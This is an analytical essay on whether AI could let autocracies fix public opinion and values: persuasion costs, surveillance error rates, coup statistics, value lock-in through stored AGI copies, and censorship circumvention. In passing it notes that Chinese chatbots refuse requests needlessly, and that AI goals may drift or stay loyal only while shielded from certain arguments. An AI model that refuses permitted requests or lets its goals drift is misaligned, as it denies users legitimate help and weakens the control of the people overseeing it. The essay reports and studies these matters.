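The cutoffs depend on how expensive persuasion is. If the cost is *kx*², a smaller *k* means cheaper persuasion for both sides.

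| *k* | Cost of moving opinion 10 points | Support for policy 1 that a rival will not overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 60% or more, 40% or less |
| 25 | 0.25 | 70% or more, 30% or less |
| 10 | 0.10 | about 82% or more, 18% or less |
| 4 | 0.04 | only 100% or 0%, where the rival breaks even |

At *k* = 4, only unanimity is safe, and if persuasion gets any cheaper, even unanimity isn't. Kunievsky's computer simulations of a much longer contest give a similar result. When persuasion is expensive, there are wide ranges in which opinion gets stuck, and when it is cheap, opinion converges on an even split. Entrenchment therefore breaks down when both sides can persuade cheaply.

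Both elites in the model have the same costs, so Kunievsky doesn't show what happens when only one of them has good AI. But his cutoffs suggest an answer, because they depend on the rival's costs. Suppose *k* falls to 4 for the first elite but stays at 25 for its rival. Support of 70% is still safe from the rival, and the first elite can now get there from an even split at a cost of 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. Being the only elite with cheap persuasion therefore matters more than how cheap it is. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan doubts that AI will persuade many people when every side is using it to compete for their attention. But if people come to rely on a few models for their knowledge of the world, she thinks whoever controls those models will have a lot of influence.

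The model leaves out much that matters to a dictator. In the model, opinion stays where an elite puts it, whereas in the experiments on chatbots most of the effect faded within months. At *k* = 25, if a majority drifted from 70% back to 65%, the rival could overturn it at a cost of only 0.56, so an elite would have to push opinion back up regularly to maintain a semi-lock. The rival also always gets its turn in office, which a dictator tries to prevent, and nobody can revolt or stage a coup. Both elites always know what *p* is.

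### How repression hides public opinion

A dictator would like to silence his critics and also know how many there are, but people who are afraid to speak don't reveal what they think. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that this is why some autocracies run opinion polls whose results only officials may see, or set up petition systems.

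The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that trying to concentrate all information in one place was a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, but could become an advantage once AI can process everything the state collects. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued the opposite in *Spirals of Delusion*. They claim that AI can weaken autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

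Suppose local officials leave complaints out of their reports because their careers depend on keeping the province calm. Software trained on the reports rates the province as content and recommends paying it less attention. Officials then record even fewer complaints, and the next version of the software gives the same rating with more confidence. In a democracy, newspapers or opposition politicians might expose the error, but in an autocracy few people can safely do so. Farrell later called the essay's arguments plausible claims, not established findings.

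Eddie Yang tests part of this idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He used a model from a Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million Weibo posts, then studied how well AI could learn to censor from such data. The more repression there was, the less accurate the AI became, especially during political crises. People had been censoring themselves, so the training data contained few examples of what they say when they stop self-censoring.

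More data of the same kind hardly helped, but posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese government could not censor them, improved the AI's accuracy considerably. Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that free countries may therefore be supplying data that makes repression work better. Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute, because people abroad discuss different things. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users in repressive states keep inventing puns and euphemisms that software has not seen.

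A government's own propaganda makes its data on public opinion less reliable. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) notes that programmers struggle to separate astroturfing from real conversation. When district officials in Zhanggong posted "I love China", their posts may have misled the government's software as well as the people who read them.

Yang's experiment is about recognising forbidden posts, which is easier than measuring how many people support the government. The blind spot may also have shrunk since. Today's language models are trained on text from all over the world, and the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested could tell criticism from mobilisation almost perfectly. But developers also train these models to avoid politics. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek had refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents for her and had got others wrong. A government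 that relied on such a model for advice would have to build an uncensored version.

### Why accurate software can still mislead a ruler

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Software that looks for dissidents needs a threshold for how suspicious someone must be before it flags them. With a low threshold, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but with a high one they miss real opponents.

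The problem is worse because active dissidents are rare. Suppose software that is right about 99% of the time checks a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

Better software can have a lower error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. Software that is 99.99% accurate would flag only about 100 innocent people alongside the ten threats, few enough for the police to investigate by hand. Roberts suggests in the same interview that greater accuracy could strengthen surveillance by reducing the backlash against it. Pan adds that Chinese officials already accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone.

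Zero-covid is the article's main example of the dilemma. Phone apps gave everyone a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine people to their homes. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, protests broke out across the country, and Beijing dropped most of the controls within weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between strictness and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". But Pan attributes the protests to lockdowns that disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. She doubts there will be a similar backlash if surveillance troubles only a few people and others believe it reduces crime.

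A ruler who only wants to know how popular he is doesn't need to be right about each individual, because he can correct the total if he knows the error rates. Suppose software labels 30% of the country as critical, but it wrongly labels 10% of loyal citizens as critics and misses 10% of the real critics. The true share of critics is 25%, since 90% of 25 plus 10% of 75 is 30. But if critics have become so careful that the software misses half of them, the same result means 50% of the country is critical.

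To tell these situations apart, the ruler needs a sample of people whose real views he knows. He could try list experiments, as outside researchers do, but they would work only if citizens believed that a government survey was anonymous.

### What surveillance could reveal

The best reply to Farrell and his co-authors is that a government doesn't have to ask people what they think if it can watch what they do. Someone who praises the government in public may complain about it to her sister, or ask a chatbot how to move her savings abroad. If the state can read these private messages as well as the public praise, it can estimate how many people are falsifying their preferences, and perhaps which ones. Roberts points out that governments used to depend on human informants and censors, who had interests of their own. A machine in the capital could read the messages without relying on a local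 official who wants to look competent.

People don't always behave cautiously when they know someone is recording them, as the browsing of students in Chen and Yang's study showed. But nobody was punishing those students for it. Once police start using private messages to make arrests, people learn what to avoid and may save their complaints for conversations away from their phones. A ruler can therefore learn more from surveillance if he rarely acts visibly on what he finds.

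Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest that exaggerated claims about AI lead people to censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor. This makes people more obedient, but the ruler learns less about what they think, because people who believe that the state sees everything will hide more.

Officials can distort automated systems too. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to suppress alerts or inflate threats, depending on whether their superiors demand stability or vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reason to overstate how well it works. Central control of the raw data would reduce some of this distortion, but the ruler would still depend on the people who maintain the system and interpret its results.

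Even with a perfect record of private opinion, a ruler wouldn't know when a revolt was coming. In Kuran's example, the revolt depended on one person becoming slightly more willing to protest, and she might not have known beforehand that she would join. A ruler with good surveillance could still react faster once the first few people had gathered.

A regime may not need to know what people think to stay in power. A reader of Farrell's post objected that the Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, and that local officials and informants may tell it enough. Poor information still makes it harder for a ruler to know whether persuasion has worked.

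### Which threats persuasion removes

Winning over the public protects a dictator only from threats that come from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik tallied the ways authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as an election. The cause was clear for 303 of the remaining leaders.

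| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. If mass persuasion had prevented all the uprisings and public pressure, and nothing else had changed, four fifths of these leaders would still have fallen.

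Shared beliefs do not prevent coups, because a general can believe everything the regime teaches and still think he should be running it. Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 even though they and Khrushchev were committed to the same party. Senior officials also see for themselves how the government works, which probably makes them harder to convince with propaganda.

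These numbers understate how useful persuasion is to a regime, for two reasons. First, Svolik counted leaders, and regimes often outlast the leaders they remove. The Soviet system lasted 27 years after Khrushchev's removal. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) therefore compiled separate data on when autocratic regimes collapsed and whether a coup, an uprising or an election ended them. Those collapses matter more than changes of leader to a regime trying to entrench itself.

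Second, the threats to a ruler change once he has defeated his inner circle. Svolik distinguishes leaders whose allies could still remove them from "established autocrats", who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. Established autocrats usually lose power in other ways. An uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, foreign troops removed Saddam Hussein, and Stalin died of a stroke. An established autocrat therefore has more to gain from winning over the public than a dictator who still has to worry about his allies.

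Popular anger can also turn insiders against a ruler. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him, protests spread, and the army then refused to keep using force. Svolik treats this as an uprising, but it might have failed if the soldiers had kept obeying orders.

### Persuasion compared with force

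A regime can deal with protesters without changing their minds, and the evidence that AI helps with this is better than the evidence that it can make people loyal. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied purchases of facial recognition by Chinese police and other security agencies. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

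Local agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Because agencies bought the technology where they expected trouble, comparing places that had more of it with places that had less wouldn't show whether it worked. The study instead used changes in the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. When the weather favoured unrest, there was less unrest in places where the police had already built up more AI than in places where they had less. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, which suggests that policing was responsible and not some general feature of high-tech cities.

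The study measures unrest with a database of news reports, so part of the result could reflect better censorship in the most heavily policed places. Beraja and colleagues stress that they don't think AI is the main reason for China's stability. The data end in 2020, before the release of the chatbots used in the persuasion experiments.

No comparable study shows that AI persuasion reduces protest. The closest evidence is the estimate for China's new textbooks, which implied only a small reduction. Buying surveillance technology also seems to help improve it. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting.

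This makes persuasion less necessary, but a regime may still want it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites research suggesting that many authoritarian governments manipulate information because it costs less than open repression. Repression also leaves people's grievances in place.

Iran shows that a regime can survive through force alone. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many kept breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government's technology had not prevented the protests or persuaded people to stay home. By Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, the government survived by shooting at crowds and bringing in foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

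The Iranian government had enough people willing to shoot protesters, while Ceaușescu did not. A regime that could convert only one group would therefore gain most from converting its soldiers and police, at least until machines can replace them. Facial recognition has already begun to change police forces in China, where agencies that bought more of it went on to hire fewer staff, and a larger share of them for desk jobs.

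## Could AI keep a population's values fixed for centuries?

A government that puts down a wave of protests by shooting protesters may stay in power for some years longer. To keep its values in force for centuries, it would also have to outlast its founders, its foreign rivals and the technology it started with. Communist schooling has influenced East Germans for decades, but it didn't keep their government in power.

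Finnveden and colleagues name four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. Changing what citizens want would help a regime mainly against rebellion. For the other three, it would need different technology or a lot of luck.

### What ended earlier regimes

Devoted citizens may fight harder for a regime, but that did not save Hitler's. He promised a thousand-year Reich, but it fell after twelve years when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies defeated it.

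Foreigners can also unsettle a regime just by living better than its citizens. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's 2008 argument that Soviet Party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Censorship might hide this from ordinary citizens, but it is harder to hide from the country's future leaders. Caplan calls this problem the totalitarian dilemma in extracts from his work on the economics website Econlib (2005). A regime lasts only if its next leaders share its aims, but they may lose faith in those aims if they see life abroad. If the regime isolates them, it falls dangerously far behind its rivals.

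A world government would escape the dilemma because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no happier neighbours. Caplan therefore thinks the greatest political danger is movement towards world government, and the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

Succession matters so much to Caplan because he thinks the founders of revolutionary dictatorships are usually the worst rulers. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he writes that revolutions favour bloodthirsty risk-takers who truly believe in the cause, and that later dictators are generally a big improvement. His example is China, where the pragmatic Deng Xiaoping came to power after Mao's death. Deng had spent his whole adult life in the Communist Party, but he still moved the country towards a market economy.

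Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. This doesn't necessarily contradict Caplan, because the average includes the many dictators whose colleagues remove them long before old age. Death may be the main limit for rulers as secure as Stalin and Mao, who both died in office. A regime could try to shape its future leaders' preferences, as monarchies have done with their heirs. Much longer lives for rulers, or rule by machines, would remove the problem of succession.

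New technology can change values without anyone intending it. Farming led larger groups to live together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. A government can't prepare its citizens for inventions it hasn't thought of. Finnveden and colleagues expect this source of change to end once society has made every major invention possible. It could stop mattering earlier if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help its opponents enough to threaten it. Until then, nothing clearly stops new technology from changing values, and AGI would itself be a technological upheaval that could do so.

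Public opinion matters most for internal rebellion. A rebellion succeeds when soldiers and other essential supporters join it or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Either persuasion or an army of machines that obey the regime could make both less likely.

### How values could outlive the people who chose them

MacAskill describes how a dominant country could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would build its police and military AI systems to obey the constitution and consult this AGI whenever the meaning was unclear. It would also store copies of the original AGI in many places and regularly reload one to check that the working versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American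 constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

A stored mind would preserve much more than a written text can. An institution could ask a copy of its founding AGI what it thinks of a new technology, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible.

Storing the copies accurately is the easier part. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and once a year the institution compares the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

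Accurate storage doesn't stop a working AGI from changing as it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AGI, new experiences might shift its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AGI, show each the evidence in a different order and let them compare conclusions. If the copies agreed, their judgement would probably reflect the original values and not the way someone had presented the evidence. If they couldn't agree, the institution could choose a safe compromise and avoid the subject in future. At the extreme, it could stop all work in philosophy or halt technological progress.

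The three researchers think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of their arguments about storage and defence, and they admit they can't rule out every source of drift. They focus on what would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would do it.

A ruler who never aged could apply his own values without any such institution. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly selfish, so copies of one brain could end up in conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

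Designing new minds, as MacAskill expects people to do after AGI, would avoid that problem if the designers could leave the selfishness out. (Caplan had already considered a biological method. Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* quotes his suggestion that a totalitarian regime might defend itself with genetic tests, because political orientation is partly inherited.)

Designed minds could keep a society's values fixed even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die, not because they change their minds. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, a democracy whose citizens all designed their children to hold the morals of the day might make no further moral progress.

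People may also be able to modify themselves. MacAskill gives the example of an extremist who proves his loyalty by making his preference for his party permanent. Someone who chose to obey a leader and to keep wanting to obey would have no motive to reverse either choice. This would be much more useful to a regime than a public oath, because people can falsify their preferences when they swear an oath, but a state that could read and edit minds would know whether the loyalty was real.

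### Why designing minds is different from persuading people

Research on propaganda and chatbots is about people who already have opinions. A chatbot's arguments have to compete with everything else a voter has heard. Someone designing a mind would have no earlier opinions to overcome, and could test different versions, discard the failures and copy the one that worked.

The evidence about persuasion is therefore little help in judging what could be done with designed minds. A government might still be able to build loyal machines even if chatbots had no lasting influence on anyone, and it wouldn't follow from almost irresistible chatbots that anyone could choose a child's politics before birth. MacAskill himself calls the ways people can change their own beliefs and preferences today "clumsy and limited".

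Experiments on training language models are more relevant. In one, training on scripted news made Llama 2 friendlier to the Chinese government. But changing a model's answers on one subject is easier than giving an AI system goals that remain stable as it learns and acts. Chinese chatbots also refuse requests needlessly, which suggests that their developers' control is still crude. Nothing comparable exists for human beings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions neuroscience and brain-computer interfaces as possible future ways to choose people's preferences.

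MacAskill's prediction that the subjects of a dictatorship would sincerely support it therefore depends mostly on engineering. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether AI systems can keep, over long periods and in unfamiliar situations, the goals their developers gave them.

### Would a regime with loyal machines need public support?

If a regime's machines could do all the work it depended on, including the fighting, its subjects could not hurt it by going on strike or deserting. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such a regime would have little or no reason to control what people thought. It could let its subjects hate it, though it would need to stop them from building dangerous weapons, and perhaps from leaving for parts of space it did not control.

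AI could also watch everyone. The same researchers estimate that in 2022, renting at least roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 a year, even if suitable AI had existed. They report that the price of computing has fallen between six-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past. At the slower rate, the annual cost per person would fall to about $2,400 after twenty years. They think watching everyone this closely would probably be unnecessary.

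They allow for an exception, since some AI systems might remain loyal only if they never came across certain arguments. The regime would then have to stop those arguments from spreading among its subjects, but it would do so to keep the AI systems loyal rather than to preserve what people believe.

Rulers may want willing subjects even when they don't need them. According to Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), more than 100 million civilians died under the brutal governments of the twentieth century, but only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to stay in power. Its main purpose was to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. A future ruler with the same ambition might reshape everybody's preferences even if he didn't need to do so to stay in power.

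Persuasion could matter much more before the loyal machines exist, because people have to build them, pay for them and hand over command, and engineers, officers, legislators and voters can still refuse. A leader might convince the public that an automated army would save soldiers' lives, or that only a stronger government could manage the dangers of new technology. The second argument might be partly true. MacAskill expects rapid technological change to create threats, such as widely available biological weapons, that surveillance could help to reduce.

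At this stage, it wouldn't matter much that a chatbot's effects fade. If a campaign won a referendum in March and most voters regretted it by December, the automated army might already be in place. Conversations would probably move fewer people on automating the army than they did on basic income in the chatbot experiment, because opinions would be firmer and opponents would be organised. But a few percentage points can decide a close vote.

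Shaping people's opinions would also still matter wherever humans kept some power. If the machines obeyed a committee of twelve, for example, the regime's values would depend on what a majority of its members wanted.

### Could beliefs become fixed without anyone planning it?

A population might also narrow its own views by accident. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that language models learn beliefs from people's writing, repeat them to other users, and then learn them again from what those users write. The paper uses "lock-in" for any set of beliefs that becomes dominant and persistent, which is a weaker condition than Finnveden and colleagues use.

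Their mathematical model has one chatbot and a group of users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user takes measurements, tells the chatbot what she now believes, and hears its summary of what everybody believes. She treats the summary as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what she said earlier. So she counts her own evidence twice and becomes overconfident, and the chatbot then learns from her overconfident beliefs.

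Whether this confidence keeps growing depends on how much the chatbot and its users trust each other. Let *N* be the number of participants including the chatbot, λ₁ the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the chatbot's. Each time confidence passes from the users to the chatbot and back, it is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the multiplier is exactly 1. If both weights are 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and only 12% of the original confidence is left after ten round trips. If both are 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and the original confidence grows almost sevenfold over the same ten trips. In that case, new measurements arrive at a steady rate while the weight of old ones grows exponentially, so the new ones can't outweigh the old. The group becomes more and more certain of roughly what its earliest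 measurements suggested.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group arrives at the true value if the multiplier is 1 or less, and never does if it is above 1. But even a slightly wrong estimate counts as false, so the theorem doesn't show that the lasting error would be large. A big population doesn't necessarily push the multiplier above 1, because people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger crowd. The model assumes the question has a correct answer, so it applies more naturally to beliefs than to preferences.

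The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them discuss four subjects taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them, then updated their own. Their opinions always ended up close together and near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers instructed the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside.

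For evidence about real people, the team analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. If the feedback loop exists, this variety should fall over time, and fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

The results were mixed. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three version changes the team could study, though for one of them other measures were unclear or conflicting. Among the most active 1% of users, all six analyses pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two effects were statistically significant.

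Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. People might have used the new versions for different tasks. They could also write about a narrower range of ideas while still disagreeing about them as much as before.

A feedback loop would tend to preserve whatever was already popular, which might not be what a ruler wanted. A government could steer the loop by filling the web with its own articles and telling developers what their chatbots may say, and China already does both. But we can't conclude from a year of conversations that beliefs would stay the same for a generation. Real people also keep learning from things outside the loop, such as the price of food.

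### Why values might change anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal rulers or machines would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. He adds that software doesn't die either, yet people keep changing it and it "consistently rots".

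Stored copies partly address this problem. An AGI-run institution could do something like bringing back a company's founders every day to check on its current managers. But the copies would have to judge a world they had never seen, and the more that world changed, the harder it would be to say what the founders' values required. The institution could therefore best protect its values by preventing change. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation.

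Stagnation is dangerous for a country with rivals. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition may push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as it did when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Early farmers were less well fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farmland could support more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and the hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. Similarly, a regime that designed its AI workers to be loyal might lose to one that designed them only to be productive.

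Assadi identifies three things that could stop such competition: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or technology that makes defending territory much easier than attacking it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defenders then lack the advantage as well. If competition takes over whenever all three are missing, it has at least a 12.5% chance of deciding the future. These numbers are only illustrative, but dismissing the possibility requires great confidence about at least one of the three.

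Competition is also the hardest source of change for technology to remove, according to *Weak point in “most important century”* by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thinks it might still end, though. A country that automated research a few months before its rivals could gain the equivalent of centuries of progress and take control of everything. The major powers might also divide up space and agree to leave one another alone. Even if competition continued, the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive might predictably win, which would narrow the world's values without preserving those of any particular regime.

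Locking in values for a very long time is much harder for one country than for a world government, because the country must deal with foreign competition as well as prevent drift. If it froze its technology to protect its values, it would probably fall behind, but keeping up would expose those values to change. Strong defences could ease this conflict, but no autocracy today has such defences or controls the whole world.

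A more general objection is that the effects of whatever people do now will eventually "wash out", as the effects of most past decisions seem to have done. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. History has kept changing partly because rulers died, rivals attacked and inventors kept inventing. If those things stopped, past change would be a poor guide to the future.

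Karnofsky adds that a society without lock-in would keep getting new chances to choose it, while a society that chose it even for a few years might never get out. A 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent state adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. This assumes that escape is impossible. If a locked-in society had a 0.1% chance of breaking free each year, lock-in would last a thousand years on average, and in the long run the society would be free about half the time. The argument also leaves open whose values would win. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in.

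People might also come to agree if they thought for long enough, in which case it would matter less who held power first. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such agreement is possible, for instance if there are objective moral truths to discover. They write that only institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions could then keep very different values. A dictatorship might well be such an institution. MacAskill points out that moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views in open debate, and that a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument.

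### How likely is it, and would it always be bad?

MacAskill judges that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which would reduce the standard deviation by about 18%. This figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation from data. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover. Those causes range from AGI-run institutions to the settlement of space, so reshaping people's preferences could account for only part of the fall.

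In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on a calculation that 80,000 Hours describes as highly simplified. No world government has ever existed, so there is no track record to check such estimates against.

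Some values might be worth keeping forever. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening in general but can imagine a good version that protected human rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except through processes its founders approved of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution might need some of the same tools as a dictatorship, including AI systems that never stopped enforcing the rules.

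In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argues that making today's best guesses permanent could preserve mistakes that nobody can see yet. He would prefer a long period of safe, open debate before humanity makes any irreversible choices. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to guarantee such a period, by limiting competition between countries, would also be strong enough to impose its own values.

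## What could keep public opinion open to change?

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists ways to keep society open to changing its values. Some would stop democracies from turning autocratic, while others would make it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves. He describes the ideas briefly and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

Few measures help both people in free countries and people whose own government is manipulating them. A law against manipulative AI does little when the government is doing the manipulating, and people in free countries rarely need software to get around censorship.

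| What the measures protect | Use to people already living under autocracy | Use in keeping free societies free |
|---|---|---|
| Access to outside information | High, until the government cuts the connection | Low while the government blocks little |
| Honest models | Some, if people can reach foreign models | High |
| Honest signals of public opinion | Some from anonymous polls, but identity checks are dangerous | Moderate |
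| Freedom from manipulation | Almost none | Moderate |
| Dispersed power | Little | High |

### Access to outside information

The students in Chen and Yang's Beijing experiment hardly read foreign news until paid quizzes gave them a reason to, and then their opinions changed. Each student could earn at most $10, so encouraging a million people this way would cost up to $10 million plus the price of the software for bypassing censorship, which a foreign government or broadcaster could afford.

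Most Iranians already have a reason to get around the censors. Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 74.4% of Iranian internet users said they used VPNs or similar tools. Interviewers asked in person, on behalf of a government ministry, so the true share may be higher. Only 24% of users kept entirely to Iranian social media platforms. But people who use these tools may not be reading much foreign news. Wide access to the internet also evidently doesn't protect a population from force, since the government had crushed mass protests by shooting people five months before the survey.

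Governments can make the tools scarcer, slower and more expensive. Filterwatch suggests that some Iranians are giving up because free tools work less well than before, and 6% of users now pay more than about $5.30 a month. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) describes increasing blocking of VPNs in Russia and removals from app stores. VPN developers reported in October that Apple's Russian store was again removing their products (Tsukayama, *Why VPNs Are Worth Defending*, 2026). Apple could refuse to remove them, but it might then have to close the store.

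AI may help governments block VPNs. Russia drafted a plan for AI that could block 95% of them, according to Amir (2026) in *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs*. The plan has since disappeared from the national roadmap, but the machine-learning filter it relied on has separate funding. Blocking 95% of VPNs would stop fewer than 95% of users, because many would move to the services that still worked.

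A government can also defeat VPNs by cutting the international connection. Iran did this to most of its people for about 88 days from February 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked the country. Vesteinsson (2026) writes in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that this was the longest nationwide shutdown the advocacy group Freedom House has recorded in 16 years of surveys. Shutdowns usually hurt businesses and officials too, but by May Iranian companies were selling "Internet Pro", which reconnected customers who paid five times the normal price and agreed to surveillance. Russia has a register of approved services that are supposed to keep working during shutdowns, though people reported in May that some did not. If such systems work, governments will lose one of their main reasons for leaving gaps in a firewall.

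Satellite internet can get around a shutdown, but Iran jammed the signals of the satellite provider Starlink. It also violently arrested a man it accused of owning a terminal, and he died as a result. In July 2026, Iran's national registry suspended the web address of Football 360, a popular sports site, which made it unreachable even with a VPN. This method wouldn't work against an outlet with a foreign web address.

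An openly available AI model can run without an internet connection once someone has downloaded it. The government can't see the questions or change the answers, and people can share copies on memory sticks. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 15 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each. The compressed version would fit on a good laptop but would be too large for most phones.

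The evidence for this idea is indirect. Chen and Yang showed that uncensored information can change opinions, but they tested newspapers, not chatbots. A downloaded model also contains no information about a protest that happened yesterday. Because anyone can retrain an open model, a government could circulate copies it had trained on its own propaganda. Developers can publish a digital fingerprint of the original so that users can check their copies, but users need a trustworthy way to get the fingerprint.

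### Honest models

If developers published their sources, outsiders could search the training data for state propaganda, as Waight and colleagues did with one public collection. Developers could also filter out such propaganda themselves. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open model covering 34 European languages.

The developers first used blacklists to remove websites linked to propaganda, which bodies such as Latvia's media regulator help to identify. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. This is consistent with Waight and colleagues' results, since most of the scripted wording they found in Chinese had spread beyond official sites. The developers then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups, based on which words tended to occur together,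 and deleted the groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people.

This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If they were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), slightly more than all the distinct Macedonian text the developers had.

The filter removes text by subject, not viewpoint, so it probably also removed reports by exiled Russian journalists on the invasion of Ukraine. It may have removed much of what gay Russians write about their own lives, which Russian law already restricts. The model can still learn about these subjects in other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues compare the model with rivals on five benchmarks, which test grammar, reading, reasoning and exam knowledge. These benchmarks can't show whether the filter made the model's political answers in Russian more accurate or only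 less informed.

Because the developers disclosed their method, critics can at least object to it. A government could use the same software to secretly remove criticism of itself. A propagandist could also get past the filter by having AI reword articles and publish them on ordinary-looking websites, perhaps in stories about health or sport.

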